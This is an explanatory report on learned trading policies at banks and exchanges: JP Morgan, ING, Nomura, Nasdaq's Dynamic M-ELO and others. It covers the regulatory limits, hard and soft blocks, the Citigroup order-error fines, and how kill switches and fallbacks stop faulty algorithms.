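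FIA says that JP Morgan reportedly completed the worldwide launch of LOXM at the end of 2017. Executives at the time expected the technology to be used next for market making and hedging. WatersTechnology's *JP Morgan Turns to Machine Learning for Options Hedging* reports that the bank later used machine learning to hedge some index options, and that the bank said this let it quote larger volumes. The term "machine learning" is too broad to show that the options desk had adopted LOXM's method.

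In 2019 JP Morgan launched a "deep neural network for algo execution", or DNA, for currency trading. It was meant to choose order placement and execution style so that trades affected the market as little as possible. FX Markets' *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank later phased it out. JP Morgan blamed complexity and problems with interpreting the data, and turned to simpler models that it could explain more easily to clients.

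It is unclear whether DNA counts as reinforcement learning, because a deep neural network can learn to predict prices, choose actions or do both. FX Markets says that JP Morgan expected the launch to "replicate reinforcement learning", which could mean that it copied the approach used in share trading or only tried to achieve a similar effect. DNA is therefore better evidence about complex models in general than about reinforcement learning.

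The withdrawal also differs from an emergency stop, since JP Morgan did not attribute it to a sudden loss or runaway orders. Institutional clients often have to justify the algorithms they use, so a bank that cannot explain an algorithm's results may have to retire it even if it works. ING's clients don't need such an explanation to accept a currency quote. This difference may help explain why ING found approval easy while JP Morgan went back to simpler models, but neither bank has published enough to show whether it does.

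### Nomura's bond quotes

Clients trading government bonds often send a dealer a request for quote, which asks for a price on a particular bond and amount. The AI company SparkCognition says Nomura used its Trading Suite to answer such requests for European government bonds. The product uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learning programs act in the same environment. It has to choose a price for one client at one moment, which makes its task harder in one respect than setting a single spread for everyone.

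SparkCognition says its system executes trades, profiles clients, predicts market trends, sets prices, manages hedging and risk, and keeps records for regulators. It also keeps quotes in line with the "senior trader's risk axis", a phrase that SparkCognition does not define but that seems to mean the amount and kind of risk the trader is willing to take. This setting offers a form of live override without retraining only if a trader can change it during the day, rather than waiting for engineers to change it between versions.

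SparkCognition also says that the quotes never show an "extreme margin". Past behaviour can't guarantee this. A hard limit on the spread could, but the page doesn't mention one. The title of the company's case study promises a doubling of profitability, but the page advertising it gives no starting figure or period. Government-bond dealers can earn much more in volatile markets, so a doubling could come from the market as well as the software.

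SparkCognition has an interest in portraying the system as a success, and it doesn't quote anyone from Nomura. Its account supports the claim that it sold Nomura a system based on reinforcement learning, but is weak evidence for how much of the bond desk the system ran. The account doesn't indicate whether Nomura still uses it.

### Barclays, HSBC and the non-bank firms

Reports about other currency dealers mostly concern prediction. *Bank FX market-makers ramp up AI usage* says that Barclays uses machine learning to improve its forecasts, while HSBC and ING use it to make the prices they show to clients more accurate. Of the three, only ING has separately claimed in public to use reinforcement learning. *Banks seek to advance predictive pricing models* gives the example of a forecasting model that uses past prices to estimate where the euro will trade against the dollar in 30 seconds or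 ten minutes.

Non-bank market makers trade with their own money and seldom discuss their methods. *Bank FX market-makers ramp up AI usage* credits them with a long record of strong revenues from predicting exchange rates and adjusting their hedges and inventory accordingly. That description comes from a journalist rather than the firms. The best evidence of their methods comes from the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, which questioned some of them in 2022.

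AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* draws on surveys and interviews with high-frequency trading firms that mainly make markets or exploit price differences. The study covered four major firms, according to AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*. Between 80% and 100% of their algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component. None of the firms used reinforcement learning, though most thought it might become promising.

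Their models were complex, with hundreds or even thousands of inputs, mostly from the order book. But the models only predicted prices, and hand-written rules turned the predictions into orders. In the AFM's simplest example, a program buys a share if a model predicts that its price will rise within a second.

If a firm keeps its prediction model separate from its trading rule, it can switch off a failed model, use a simpler forecast and keep the rule. A learned policy chooses the actions itself, so if it fails, the firm also needs another way to choose them.

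The AFM also found that firms' answers could depend on how a question was worded. A firm might deny using machine learning in its trading because its trading rules are conventional, even though those rules depend on a machine-learning forecast. Journalists and marketing departments can also exaggerate a forecasting tool's role by describing it as an AI trader.

The study is four years old, and the AFM warned that its results were a snapshot that did not represent high-frequency trading as a whole. Some of the four firms may have adopted reinforcement learning since then. ING's model does not contradict the study, because the sample did not include bank currency desks.

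### What the surveys count

More recent surveys cover many more firms, but their questions are broader. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the Bank's fourth survey with the FCA. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, up from 75% in 2024. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported, so the 86% figure covers much software unrelated to trading.

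According to Lewis Silkin, 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as executing trades, even counting planned deployments. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) also reports that autonomous trading and execution remain limited.

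Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) bases most of its detailed findings on only 105 firms that completed the full survey, and 2% of that group is about two firms. The respondents also changed between surveys, so the rise from 75% to 86% is an unreliable measure of growth.

A more basic problem with using the survey to count reinforcement-learning systems is that a bank might not consider a spread-setting policy an "agent". Most of the agents the survey covers recommend actions to people, and the bank might report the policy with its other machine-learning models or its ordinary trading software. The low figure therefore does not rule out several systems like ING's. A small number of users could also have a large effect, since the ten largest respondents accounted for 62% of all the AI systems that firms rated as highly material.

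The AFM's recent figures also lack a separate count for reinforcement learning. *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (AFM, 2026) found that 53% of 323 firms used AI or planned to do so within a year. Among the proprietary traders in the sample, the adoption rate was 72%. That is a share of firms of all sizes, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier study's 80% to 100%, which was a share of algorithms at four large firms. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, notes that the AFM also sees growing use of "advanced/self-learning algorithms", a category that may include reinforcement learning.

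FMSB's review comes closest to describing what AI does inside a trading system. It distinguishes between support tools, such as software that reads trade documents, models that supply forecasts, and AI that forms part of the system's decision logic. ING's model and Aiden belong in the last group. Forecasting modules are common in the review, which is consistent with the AFM's study and the reports on Barclays. But FMSB doesn't say how many firms use each type, and its reinforcement-learning cases are only illustrative.

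The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) calls for clear standards of accountability "before AI trading agents are deployed at scale". The regulator evidently did not think they had been deployed at scale by April 2026. Together with the named cases, the surveys suggest that machine learning is common in trading and is mostly used to make predictions. A few banks have let a learned policy choose prices or orders, within limits that other software enforces.

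### Gaps in the public record

No public audit supports the performance claims for any of the five systems. To check Bevan's claim, an outsider would need the results of ING's model and its traders on similar client business, over the same period and after hedging costs. The outsider would also need to know how often traders intervened, because if they took over whenever the market became difficult, the model's average would partly reflect the traders' judgement.

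Supervisors receive some evidence. Article 9 of RTS 6 requires firms to assess their trading systems, algorithms and controls every year. The AFM announced that it would request the validation reports from some investment firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026, with AI among its priorities. Supervisors could use those reports to answer many of the questions interviews leave open, but the firms write the reports themselves and the public does not see them.

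Failures are even harder to count than successes, because banks have a commercial reason to announce a new system and little reason to announce that they have stopped using it. Of the five systems, only DNA was clearly withdrawn, and this became public because JP Morgan discussed it. The lack of news about LOXM since its launch could mean that it is in routine use, has been renamed or has been quietly retired.

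Public descriptions of how to stop these systems are brief. ING has a button to stop its model and a team responsible for monitoring it. JP Morgan put LOXM inside its general risk framework, and SparkCognition refers to a trader's risk preferences. None of the three has published the loss or price error that would trigger a stop, the method that would take over, or the result of a drill.

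## Limits and automatic fallbacks

A faulty policy can send thousands of quotes before a supervisor reacts, so the first protection has to be automatic. Banks that use learned policies publish little about their limits. But EU law sets a minimum for firms that trade by algorithm, and Nasdaq had to describe the limits on its reinforcement-learning system in detail to get its regulator's approval.

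### Checks on every order

Article 15 of RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), lists the checks a firm must run before an order enters a venue's order book. ESMA reads the article as covering orders of every size, including market makers' quotes. A price a bank streams directly to a client doesn't go to a venue, so a desk like ING's would need equivalent checks of its own.

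The table applies these checks to an invented market maker in a share that trades at €50. Its learned policy normally sends orders for 1,000 shares.

| Control | Example setting | Fault it would stop | Fault it would let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 2% of the last traded price | A bid of €55 when volatility is far above anything in training | A bid of €50.60, which is 1.2% too high |
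| Maximum order value | €250,000 | An order for 10,000 shares, worth €500,000 | A hundred orders for 1,000 shares each |
| Maximum order volume | 4,000 shares | An order for 4,500 shares, worth only €225,000 | The same hundred orders |
| Message limit | 100 new, changed or cancelled orders a second | Switching between two quotes 500 times a second | Misleading orders placed and cancelled ten times a second |
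| Execution throttle | 50 repeated executions | Buying the same share without end | Losses on the first 50 trades |

For this share, the value and volume limits take effect at nearly the same order size, but at other prices they don't. An order for 1,000 shares at €500 is worth €500,000, while an order for 300,000 shares at €0.50 is worth only €150,000. ESMA therefore expects a firm to set the limits for each instrument it trades.

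Article 15 requires price collars to apply over a period of time as well as to each order. Suppose the policy raises its bid from €50 by 1% five times and finds a seller each time. Each trade raises the last traded price, so no order breaks the 2% collar, yet the policy ends up paying €52.55. A second collar that limits the rise to 4% in ten minutes would block any bid above €52.

The throttle is the most drastic control in the table because it disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The other controls only reject individual orders, and the policy can still send more.

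Trading venues run checks too. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires them to apply their own price collars and maximum order sizes, and a related article in the FCA handbook limits how many orders each member can send per second. ESMA tells firms not to rely on these checks alone. A venue sees only the orders that reach it, so it cannot tell when a firm is building the same position on five venues at once.

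### Limits on positions and losses

A policy can lose money steadily without sending any order that looks wrong. Suppose the market maker's policy mistakenly keeps bidding €50.60 for shares that nobody else would buy above €50. Each purchase of 1,000 shares loses €600 but passes the price, value, volume and message checks. The throttle stops the buying after 50 purchases, when the firm has lost €30,000 and owns 50,000 shares. An inventory cap of 20,000 shares would have stopped it at a loss of €12,000. A loss limit of €10,000 would have stopped it after the seventeenth purchase, at a loss of €10,200.

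RTS 6 provides a legal basis for such limits but sets no numbers. Firms must block orders that threaten their own risk thresholds, and for derivatives they must control the largest long and short positions a strategy can hold. A firm must also count every order toward its limits as soon as it sends it. If the policy holds 18,000 shares and has three unfilled bids for 1,000 each, its position could reach 21,000 without another order, but a cap based only on completed trades would count 18,000.

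An inventory cap for a market maker should block only trades that enlarge the position. At 20,000 shares, the system should stop bidding but keep offering to sell, because blocking both sides would trap the firm in the position that triggered the cap. A loss limit depends on a current price, so if the price feed freezes, new losses don't appear and the limit never triggers.

A designer can also restrict the actions available to the policy, for example by letting it choose only spreads between 2 and 8 cents. This rules out absurd quotes, but also sensible ones in unusual conditions. In the earlier worked example of the classical formula, doubling the volatility widened the best spread from 1.69 to 2.89. A policy with a maximum spread of 2 would have had to quote too narrowly just as the risk rose. Tight bounds on a pricing policy therefore need a fallback, such as a fixed wide spread that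 takes over above a certain level of volatility.

### Why the limits sit outside the policy

A penalty in the reward cannot replace a limit, because training teaches the policy to weigh the penalty against profit. If the penalty is 0.05q² for an inventory of q units, a sixth unit adds 0.05 × (36 − 25) = 0.55 for one step. A policy that maximizes one-step reward would still buy that unit if the expected profit from the trade were 0.60. A cap of five units blocks the purchase regardless of its expected profit.

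A policy that never held more than five units in training may hold more when market conditions differ from those in its training data. Nobody can test a neural network under every combination of market conditions, but a few lines of conventional code that compare a position with a limit are easy to test. The code also stays the same when the firm retrains the policy.

ESMA recommends hard-coding limits within an algorithm where possible, and it allows firms to build the checks into the software that generates quotes. The limits can still sit outside the learned policy, because a trading algorithm usually contains much more than that policy. Conventional code in the same program can check each action the policy outputs, as long as training cannot alter that code. Ideally, the checking code also has its own price feed.

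ESMA's guidance on setting these limits lists reinforcement learning among the technologies that firms use to generate trading signals. Firms should consider the full range of signals that their systems could act on. For a learned policy, that means setting limits that account for the most extreme action it could take, even if it has behaved moderately in every test.

ESMA also expects firms to count how often each limit triggers, which helps them supervise a learned policy. If a limit that used to block two orders a day begins to block two hundred, the market has probably moved away from the training data, or a new version of the policy is repeatedly reaching its limits. A limit that has never blocked anything may be too loose.

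### Nasdaq's learned timer

Nasdaq's Dynamic M-ELO is the best-documented example of a learned policy inside fixed limits. A midpoint extended life order (M-ELO) is a hidden order that trades halfway between the best bid and offer in the US market, but only after a holding period. The wait protects patient investors from faster traders who would otherwise trade with them just before the price moved, but a long wait also makes them miss trades. Nasdaq set the period at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020.

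In the dynamic version, a reinforcement-learning policy sets the period separately for each stock. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023) reproduces Nasdaq's description of the policy. Every 30 seconds, the policy keeps the period the same or changes it by 0.25 or 0.5 ms in either direction. It bases the decision on 142 categories of data, such as the spread, the variability of prices and the number of firms placing sell orders. The period starts each day at 1.25 ms and normally must stay between 0.25 and 2.5 ms. One bad decision can therefore change the period by at most 0.5 ms, and moving from the shortest period to the longest takes at least five decisions.

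Those small steps also prevent the policy from reacting to a sudden shock. Kafkes, Puig Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Artificial Intelligence & Reinforcement Learning Methods Towards Improving Execution Outcomes*, the white paper by Nasdaq's own developers, report that early versions suffered isolated bad trades when prices jumped between decisions. They added a separate "stability protection mechanism" that follows a fixed rule:

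1. Whenever the best bid or offer changes, the system finds the highest and lowest midpoints of the past three seconds.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold for that share. The threshold is the gap that would have marked about 1% of the previous trading day as unstable, or roughly four minutes.
3. If the gap is larger than the threshold, the holding period goes to 12 ms for 750 ms. Each further unstable reading restarts the 750 ms.
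4. Once prices settle, the period returns to the policy's latest choice.

In Nasdaq's example, a share's midpoint ranges from $10.00 to $10.05 in three seconds. This $0.05 range exceeds the share's $0.03 threshold and triggers the override.

One weakness of the rule is that it measures instability against the previous day. The threshold rises after a turbulent day, so the same five-cent move might not trigger the override the next day. Kafkes and colleagues considered more sophisticated versions but found this one good enough.

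The wait also goes to 12 ms if the policy's signal fails to arrive, and it stays there until a later scheduled decision restores the signal. After a trading halt, the wait is 12 ms until the next decision. All three fallbacks use a wait longer than the old fixed 10 ms. If they trigger unnecessarily, investors miss some trades, which usually costs less than trading at a price about to move. A market maker has no equally safe setting to fall back on, because a very wide spread still leaves it holding its existing inventory.

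### The regulator's reasoning

The SEC accepted that outsiders could not work out what the policy would do. It called the model's complete details "not readily intelligible" for most purposes and said that predicting a particular holding period was "immensely difficult". It approved the system anyway, relying heavily on the fixed numerical bounds, which the policy cannot leave whatever it learns.

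R.T. Leuchtkafer, who wrote four letters to the SEC about the proposal, objected that Nasdaq would be exercising discretion over customers' orders, as brokers do but exchanges are not allowed to. The policy is frozen between retrainings, but the same order in the same market conditions could face a different wait in August than in May because Nasdaq would have retrained the policy in between. He also argued that the published rules did not fully disclose how the system would behave. Nasdaq replied that the policy follows a mathematical procedure from which it cannot deviate, and that its goals and inputs are disclosed in advance.

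The SEC sided with Nasdaq. Its answer to the legal question is reasonable, since nobody at the exchange decides how to treat a particular order. But Leuchtkafer is still right that, in practice, an investor can know the shortest and longest possible waits without knowing which to expect.

Nasdaq retrains the policy weekly, outside market hours, and uses the new version only if it improves on the current one. According to Kafkes and colleagues, retraining freezes the first layers of the network and adjusts the later ones using recent data. Retraining can change the weight the policy gives each input, but Nasdaq needs SEC approval to change the inputs themselves, the range, the step size or the override trigger. If it expects a new version to change results by 10% or more, it must alert traders beforehand.

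The test for a new version covers only fill rates and mark-outs, the two results the policy aims to improve. A version could pass while treating some shares worse. Nasdaq has separately committed to checking periodically for bias between participants.

### The simulated results

The fill rate is the number of shares traded divided by the number of shares in incoming orders. The mark-out measures how far the midpoint moves in the second after a trade. Kafkes and colleagues define it, in hundredths of a percentage point (basis points), as:

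mark-out = 10,000 × |midpoint at the trade − midpoint one second later| ÷ midpoint one second later

If a trade takes place at $20.00 and the midpoint is $20.01 a second later, Nasdaq's mark-out is 5 basis points. It would be almost the same if the midpoint had fallen to $19.99. Nasdaq ignores the direction because a move that helps the buyer hurts the seller, and both are its customers. A market maker's mark-out does distinguish between a gain and a loss.

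In simulations covering the first quarter of 2022, Dynamic M-ELO raised the fill rate by 20.3% and reduced mark-outs by 11.4% compared with the fixed 10 ms wait. These are relative changes, so a fill rate of 10% would rise to about 12%, and a mark-out of 5 basis points would fall to about 4.4. Nasdaq also reports a combined improvement of 31.7%, but this is just the sum of the two percentages, which measure different things.

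The averages, which Nasdaq weights by trading volume, overstate the improvement for the typical share. The median improvement was 11.8% in fill rates and 3.8% in mark-outs. At least a quarter of shares had worse mark-outs than before. The average gain in fill rates was higher than even the 75th-percentile gain of 18.0%, so a minority of shares must account for much of it.

Part of the improvement also came from shortening the wait rather than from learning when to change it. When Kafkes and colleagues compared the policy with several fixed timers, it beat all but the shortest, 0.25 ms, on the combined score. That timer filled more orders but had worse mark-outs. The case for the learned policy therefore depends on how much investors value protection from price moves. If they cared only about filling orders, the 0.25 ms timer would do better and would involve no learning to supervise.

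The simulator's developers had to guess how traders would behave with a shorter wait. They used each firm's past cancellations to estimate when it would cancel an order, and they checked the simulator against real trading only at 10 ms, the one setting for which they had current records. Firms might well change their habits once the wait became shorter and less predictable. The white paper and the SEC's order both predate the launch, so they don't show how the timer has performed with real orders or whether Nasdaq still offers it.

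### Who can step in

Nasdaq told the SEC that it would monitor the use of these orders in real time and watch for manipulation. If it found that the holding periods were not serving their purpose or were harming the market, it would "seek to make further re-calibrations". It also promised to keep every version of the policy for the SEC to inspect, and to publish monthly statistics on fill rates, mark-outs and how often the timer changes.

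The order does not describe a manual switch for returning all shares to a fixed wait, or name anyone who could use one. Nasdaq may have one among its ordinary controls, since the system falls under the SEC's rules on exchange technology. If not, it could build one from the automatic fallback for a missing signal. If staff cut off the policy's signal, every share would go to a 12 ms wait at its next scheduled decision.

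The limits work unusually well here because the policy controls little. The SEC calculated that M-ELO orders made up about 0.12% of the value of US share trading in July 2023. Investors who dislike the wait can choose another order type. By contrast, a policy that sets a bank's spreads can lose the bank money on every trade, and no range of spreads is both narrow enough to prevent losses and wide enough for a crisis.

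### Hard and soft blocks

Nobody at Nasdaq can waive the timer's bounds during the day. Firms' own trading systems usually combine hard blocks like these with soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory under RTS 6 and strongly recommends adding soft blocks with lower thresholds.

The trading, risk management and compliance functions should set the hard blocks together. A trader must not split a blocked order into smaller pieces to get around a block. RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only for a specific trade, and only after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

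Execution algorithms normally split orders into smaller ones, so ESMA wants limits on the original "parent" order as well as on each "child" order. The firm should also check the running total. Suppose a client wants to sell 100,000 shares and the algorithm sends 1,000 at a time. If a fault stops the algorithm from recording completed sales, it could keep sending normal-looking orders indefinitely. Checking the running total would stop it at 100,000.

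ESMA recommends that dismissing a soft block's warning take real effort, such as retyping the order's details. This makes sense when a person enters the order, but streamed quotes cannot wait for a person to respond. When a learned policy sets the quotes, a soft block can realistically do little more than alert the monitoring staff while the order goes ahead, so hard blocks and automatic fallbacks have to provide the protection.

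Even a correct rejection can do harm if only one of two linked orders then goes through. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an incident at Citigroup's London trading firm in May 2018. A client wanted to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a position between banks. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted an order for 2 million shares without a price limit. They noticed the rejected sale only after the market had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. An automated desk could make a similar mistake if a limit blocked its hedges but let the client trades continue.

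### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A much larger error at the same firm four years later tested both kinds of block. A human made it, and no learning system was involved, but it is still useful evidence about limits because the controls had to handle a huge unintended order, as they would if a learned policy had produced it.

On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion. Because a data feed was missing, the system used −1 in place of the price, and the field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

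A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them, and the rest were soft. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once without reading to the end. One of them was about the total value of the basket, but it could not display the amount because of the missing data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the remaining total of about $196 billion.

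The table follows the basket through Citigroup's systems, using the FCA's rounded figures.

| Stage | Number of share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the electronic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

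Automatic controls thus blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket's value. The orders that could still trade were worth more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion, mainly because the chosen algorithm spread its orders over the whole day to match the volume-weighted average price. This slow pace came from the trading style rather than a safety control, and a faster algorithm would have sold more in the same time.

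The monitoring staff did not stop the trading. One team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. Another sent an email 20 minutes after the trading had ended. The trader noticed the problem at 09:07, eleven minutes after entering the basket, when a large and growing short position appeared where there should have been a long one. Cancelling the basket took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. By then a broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. The error cost Citigroup $48 million.

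The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but nobody had introduced it in London. London's existing hard block applied to each share separately and allowed up to $2 billion per order. The PRA also criticised the firm for testing its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them.

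Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and had not reviewed it since. A firm could easily make the same mistake with a learned policy if it loosens the policy's limits to keep trading in a crisis and then forgets to tighten them.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA, describes the PRA's case as the first enforcement action under that regulator's algorithmic trading rules.

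Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had cut the limit for each share order to $250 million, restored the 5% price control and added a hard block on baskets above $4 billion. It also added a block on orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, which the FCA says would have cancelled every order in the basket. The $4 billion block is about 70 times the size of the intended trade, so on its own it would still let through a basket ten times too large.

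## What a kill switch does

When an error gets past a firm's limits, someone has to stop the trading. The Citigroup trader needed several attempts and three and a half minutes to cancel the mistaken basket. A kill switch should let someone stop the trading with one decision that takes effect immediately. It does not undo trades, so the firm still owns whatever the faulty system bought and owes whatever it sold short.

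### From trigger to restart

Suppose a learned policy quotes euros against dollars, both on trading venues and directly to clients. After a software update, it receives its inventory with the wrong sign and treats a long position as a short one. The more euros the desk holds, the higher the policy bids to buy more. Its prices stay close to the market and the position stays below the desk's cap of €50 million, so no limit stops it. The table uses this hypothetical fault as its example.

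| Time | What happens | Euros held afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | An alert shows inventory rising while the policy raises its bids | €30 million |
| 10:00:40 | A trader decides to stop the policy | €37 million |
| 10:00:41 | The system blocks new orders and quotes and starts cancelling old ones | €37 million |
| 10:00:42 | Three purchases complete before the cancellations take effect | €40 million |
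| 10:04:00 | The desk sells the position at a price 20 pips lower | None |
| 10:06:00 | A fixed rule starts quoting a wide spread | Close to none |
| Next day | The firm authorises a restart with the corrected input | Close to none |

The European Commission's RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event, and both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor the algorithm's trading. Compliance staff must always be able to reach whoever holds the kill switch, or have direct access to it themselves. Several people could therefore see a reason to stop the algorithm, so the firm needs to decide in advance which of them can do so without asking permission. RTS 6 requires a written policy on using the switch but leaves its content to the firm. A useful policy would set numerical thresholds for using the switch, such as a loss of $50,000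 in five minutes.

A program could also have made the decision. An automatic check comparing the direction of the skew with that of the inventory would have caught this fault before the alert did. But it would need a separate source of inventory data, because the wrong sign would make the check fail too.

The switch blocks new orders before it cancels existing ones, because a policy that is still running would replace its cancelled orders. The block should sit between the policy and every outgoing connection, because a switch that only tells the policy's own program to stop may fail when that program has frozen.

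Cancelling orders takes time because each cancellation is a message to a venue and counts towards the firm's message limit. If the limit is 100 messages a second, a firm with 600 resting orders would need six seconds to cancel them one by one. The kill switch therefore needs an exemption from the limit or a command that cancels many orders at once. Firms must test every year that their controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months.

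An order can still trade before its cancellation reaches the venue. The three late purchases in the example raise the position from €37 million to €40 million, so a trader who hedged the €37 million shown when they pressed the button would leave €3 million exposed. The desk has to compare its own records with the venues' records to find its true position. RTS 6 requires firms to do this in real time if the venues supply the information in real time.

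The desk now has to hedge. One pip is 0.0001, so the desk loses $4,000 on its €40 million for each pip the euro falls, or $80,000 if it sells after a fall of 20 pips. Selling €10 million after each 5-pip fall would have lost $5,000, $10,000, $15,000 and $20,000, or $50,000 in total. Selling everything after the first 5 pips would have lost $32,000 if the sale itself had moved the price against the desk by an average of 3 more. The euro might have risen instead, but a desk that waits for that is speculating with a position nobody chose.

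A kill switch that blocks every order from the firm also blocks the orders traders need to hedge open positions, unless they have an exempt account or can telephone another dealer. RTS 6 requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown.

The fallback must not share the fault that caused the stop. A simple rule that skewed its quotes according to inventory would use the same inventory figure, with the wrong sign, and also bid too high. A fixed spread centred on the market price doesn't need an inventory figure. Traders could also quote by hand, but only in a few currency pairs at a time.

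Switching a frozen policy back on without correcting it would bring the fault back. Staff could replay the morning's data in a test environment to check that the corrected policy lowers its bids as inventory rises. RTS 6 requires a person chosen by senior management to review any material change before it goes live. ESMA says firms should consider testing again after changes to kill-switch logic, so a firm that adds a trigger after an incident should test the trigger as well.

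The policy's behaviour after a restart also depends on the state of the market and the desk. If the policy uses the last few minutes of prices and trades, the stop leaves a gap in its inputs. If the desk hasn't hedged, the policy starts with an inventory of €40 million, perhaps more than it ever held in training, and could quote very low prices to sell it. A cautious firm would restart with little inventory, complete recent data and small limits.

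### Where a stop can act

A firm may need to stop either a single policy or all its trading, depending on the situation. Each level of kill switch has a weakness that another level can cover.

| Level | What it stops | What goes wrong if it is the only one |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | The orders and quotes of one policy | It cannot stop a fault in shared software, such as the program that routes orders |
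| One trader | Every algorithm that the trader runs | Another trader's copy of the same policy carries on |
| The desk | All trading in a group of products | It stops sound hedges too, and misses the same fault on another desk |
| The firm | All the firm's orders, including those it handles for clients | Staff may hesitate to use it because it is so disruptive |
| The broker providing access | Everything that a client sends through that broker | The client may still be trading through a second broker |
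| The venue | One member's orders on that venue | Orders on other venues and prices sent directly to clients remain |

The narrow switches depend on accurate order labels. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent to a venue. If two policies share a label, the firm can't withdraw one policy's orders without withdrawing the other's.

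Wide switches need more care. ESMA's example is a button at the highest level of a single system, with "adequate and gradual procedures" to limit market disorder. A firm might first stop the policy, then the desk if losses continue, and then everything. But it must still be able to go straight to the last step, because a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order.

When a broker lets a client send orders to a venue under the broker's trading code, RTS 6 requires the broker to be able to stop those orders and suspend the client's access. The broker's controls must be separate from the client's, so they should still work if the client's switch has failed. But the broker sees only part of the client's business. If a client buys shares through one broker and hedges them through another, and the second broker stops the client's orders, the purchases continue without a hedge.

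ESMA's briefing says that a firm that outsources an algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent or help. A bank that rents its pricing software therefore needs a switch on its own side of the connection. Otherwise, it may have to wait minutes for the supplier's helpdesk to answer.

### What the rules require

The kill function that Article 12 of RTS 6 requires must cover clients' orders as well as those of the firm's own traders and desks. It must work immediately, but the firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. These duties can conflict when the firm is a large part of the market, because cancelling every order at once may itself move prices. RTS 6 deals with this partly by requiring tests. Testing before deployment must ensure that staff can switch the algorithm off in stressed markets, and the firm must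 test its shutdown arrangements every year.

The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/584, known as RTS 7, requires trading venues to set conditions for their members' use of kill switches and to have a policy on members' duty to operate one. The venue's own kill function is a backup for cases such as a member being unable to delete its orders. The venue must also be able to suspend a member on its own initiative or at the request of the member, a clearing member or the regulator. After a suspension by the venue or the regulator, the venue can cancel the member's remaining orders, so people outside the firm can stop a reinforcement-learning policy even if the firm's staff disagree.

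Completed trades are harder to remove. RTS 7 requires venues to be able to revoke trades when their own systems malfunction, and to publish a policy on cancelling trades more generally. A firm whose reinforcement-learning policy made a bad trade has no automatic right to reverse it. Linklaters' *ESMA finalises rules on SI notification, the volume cap and circuit breakers* reports that ESMA has sent the Commission a new standard, RTS 7a, on circuit breakers and the resilience of venues. RTS 7, the 2017 regulation, was still in force in September 2026.

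The US Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies to brokers and dealers with market access and focuses on preventing orders from going out. It has no direct counterpart to Article 12. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the rule's main requirements. A firm needs controls that block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold, and controls against duplicate orders and orders of an abnormal price or size. The firm must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

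The capital threshold is in effect an automatic kill switch, because it blocks any order that would breach it. The SEC also interpreted the rule's general duty to manage risk as covering what staff do in an emergency, and found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A US firm therefore needs a plan for stopping its system manually, even though the rule doesn't require a stop button.

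### When the connection fails

A firm can't send cancellations over a broken connection, so its old orders may stay in the market while prices move. With cancel-on-disconnect, the venue cancels a member's resting orders when the connection drops. RTS 7 requires venues to include this command in the tests that members must complete before they deploy or substantially update a trading system. The tests also cover the loss of market data and the resumption of trading later the same day.

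A connection can fail without either side receiving an error message, so the firm's and the venue's computers send each other short signals called heartbeats at regular intervals. If they exchange one every second and treat three missed signals as a failure, the venue starts cancelling the firm's orders about three seconds after the link is lost. A shorter interval protects the firm sooner but increases the risk that a brief network delay will cancel good orders. This is most likely when markets are busy.

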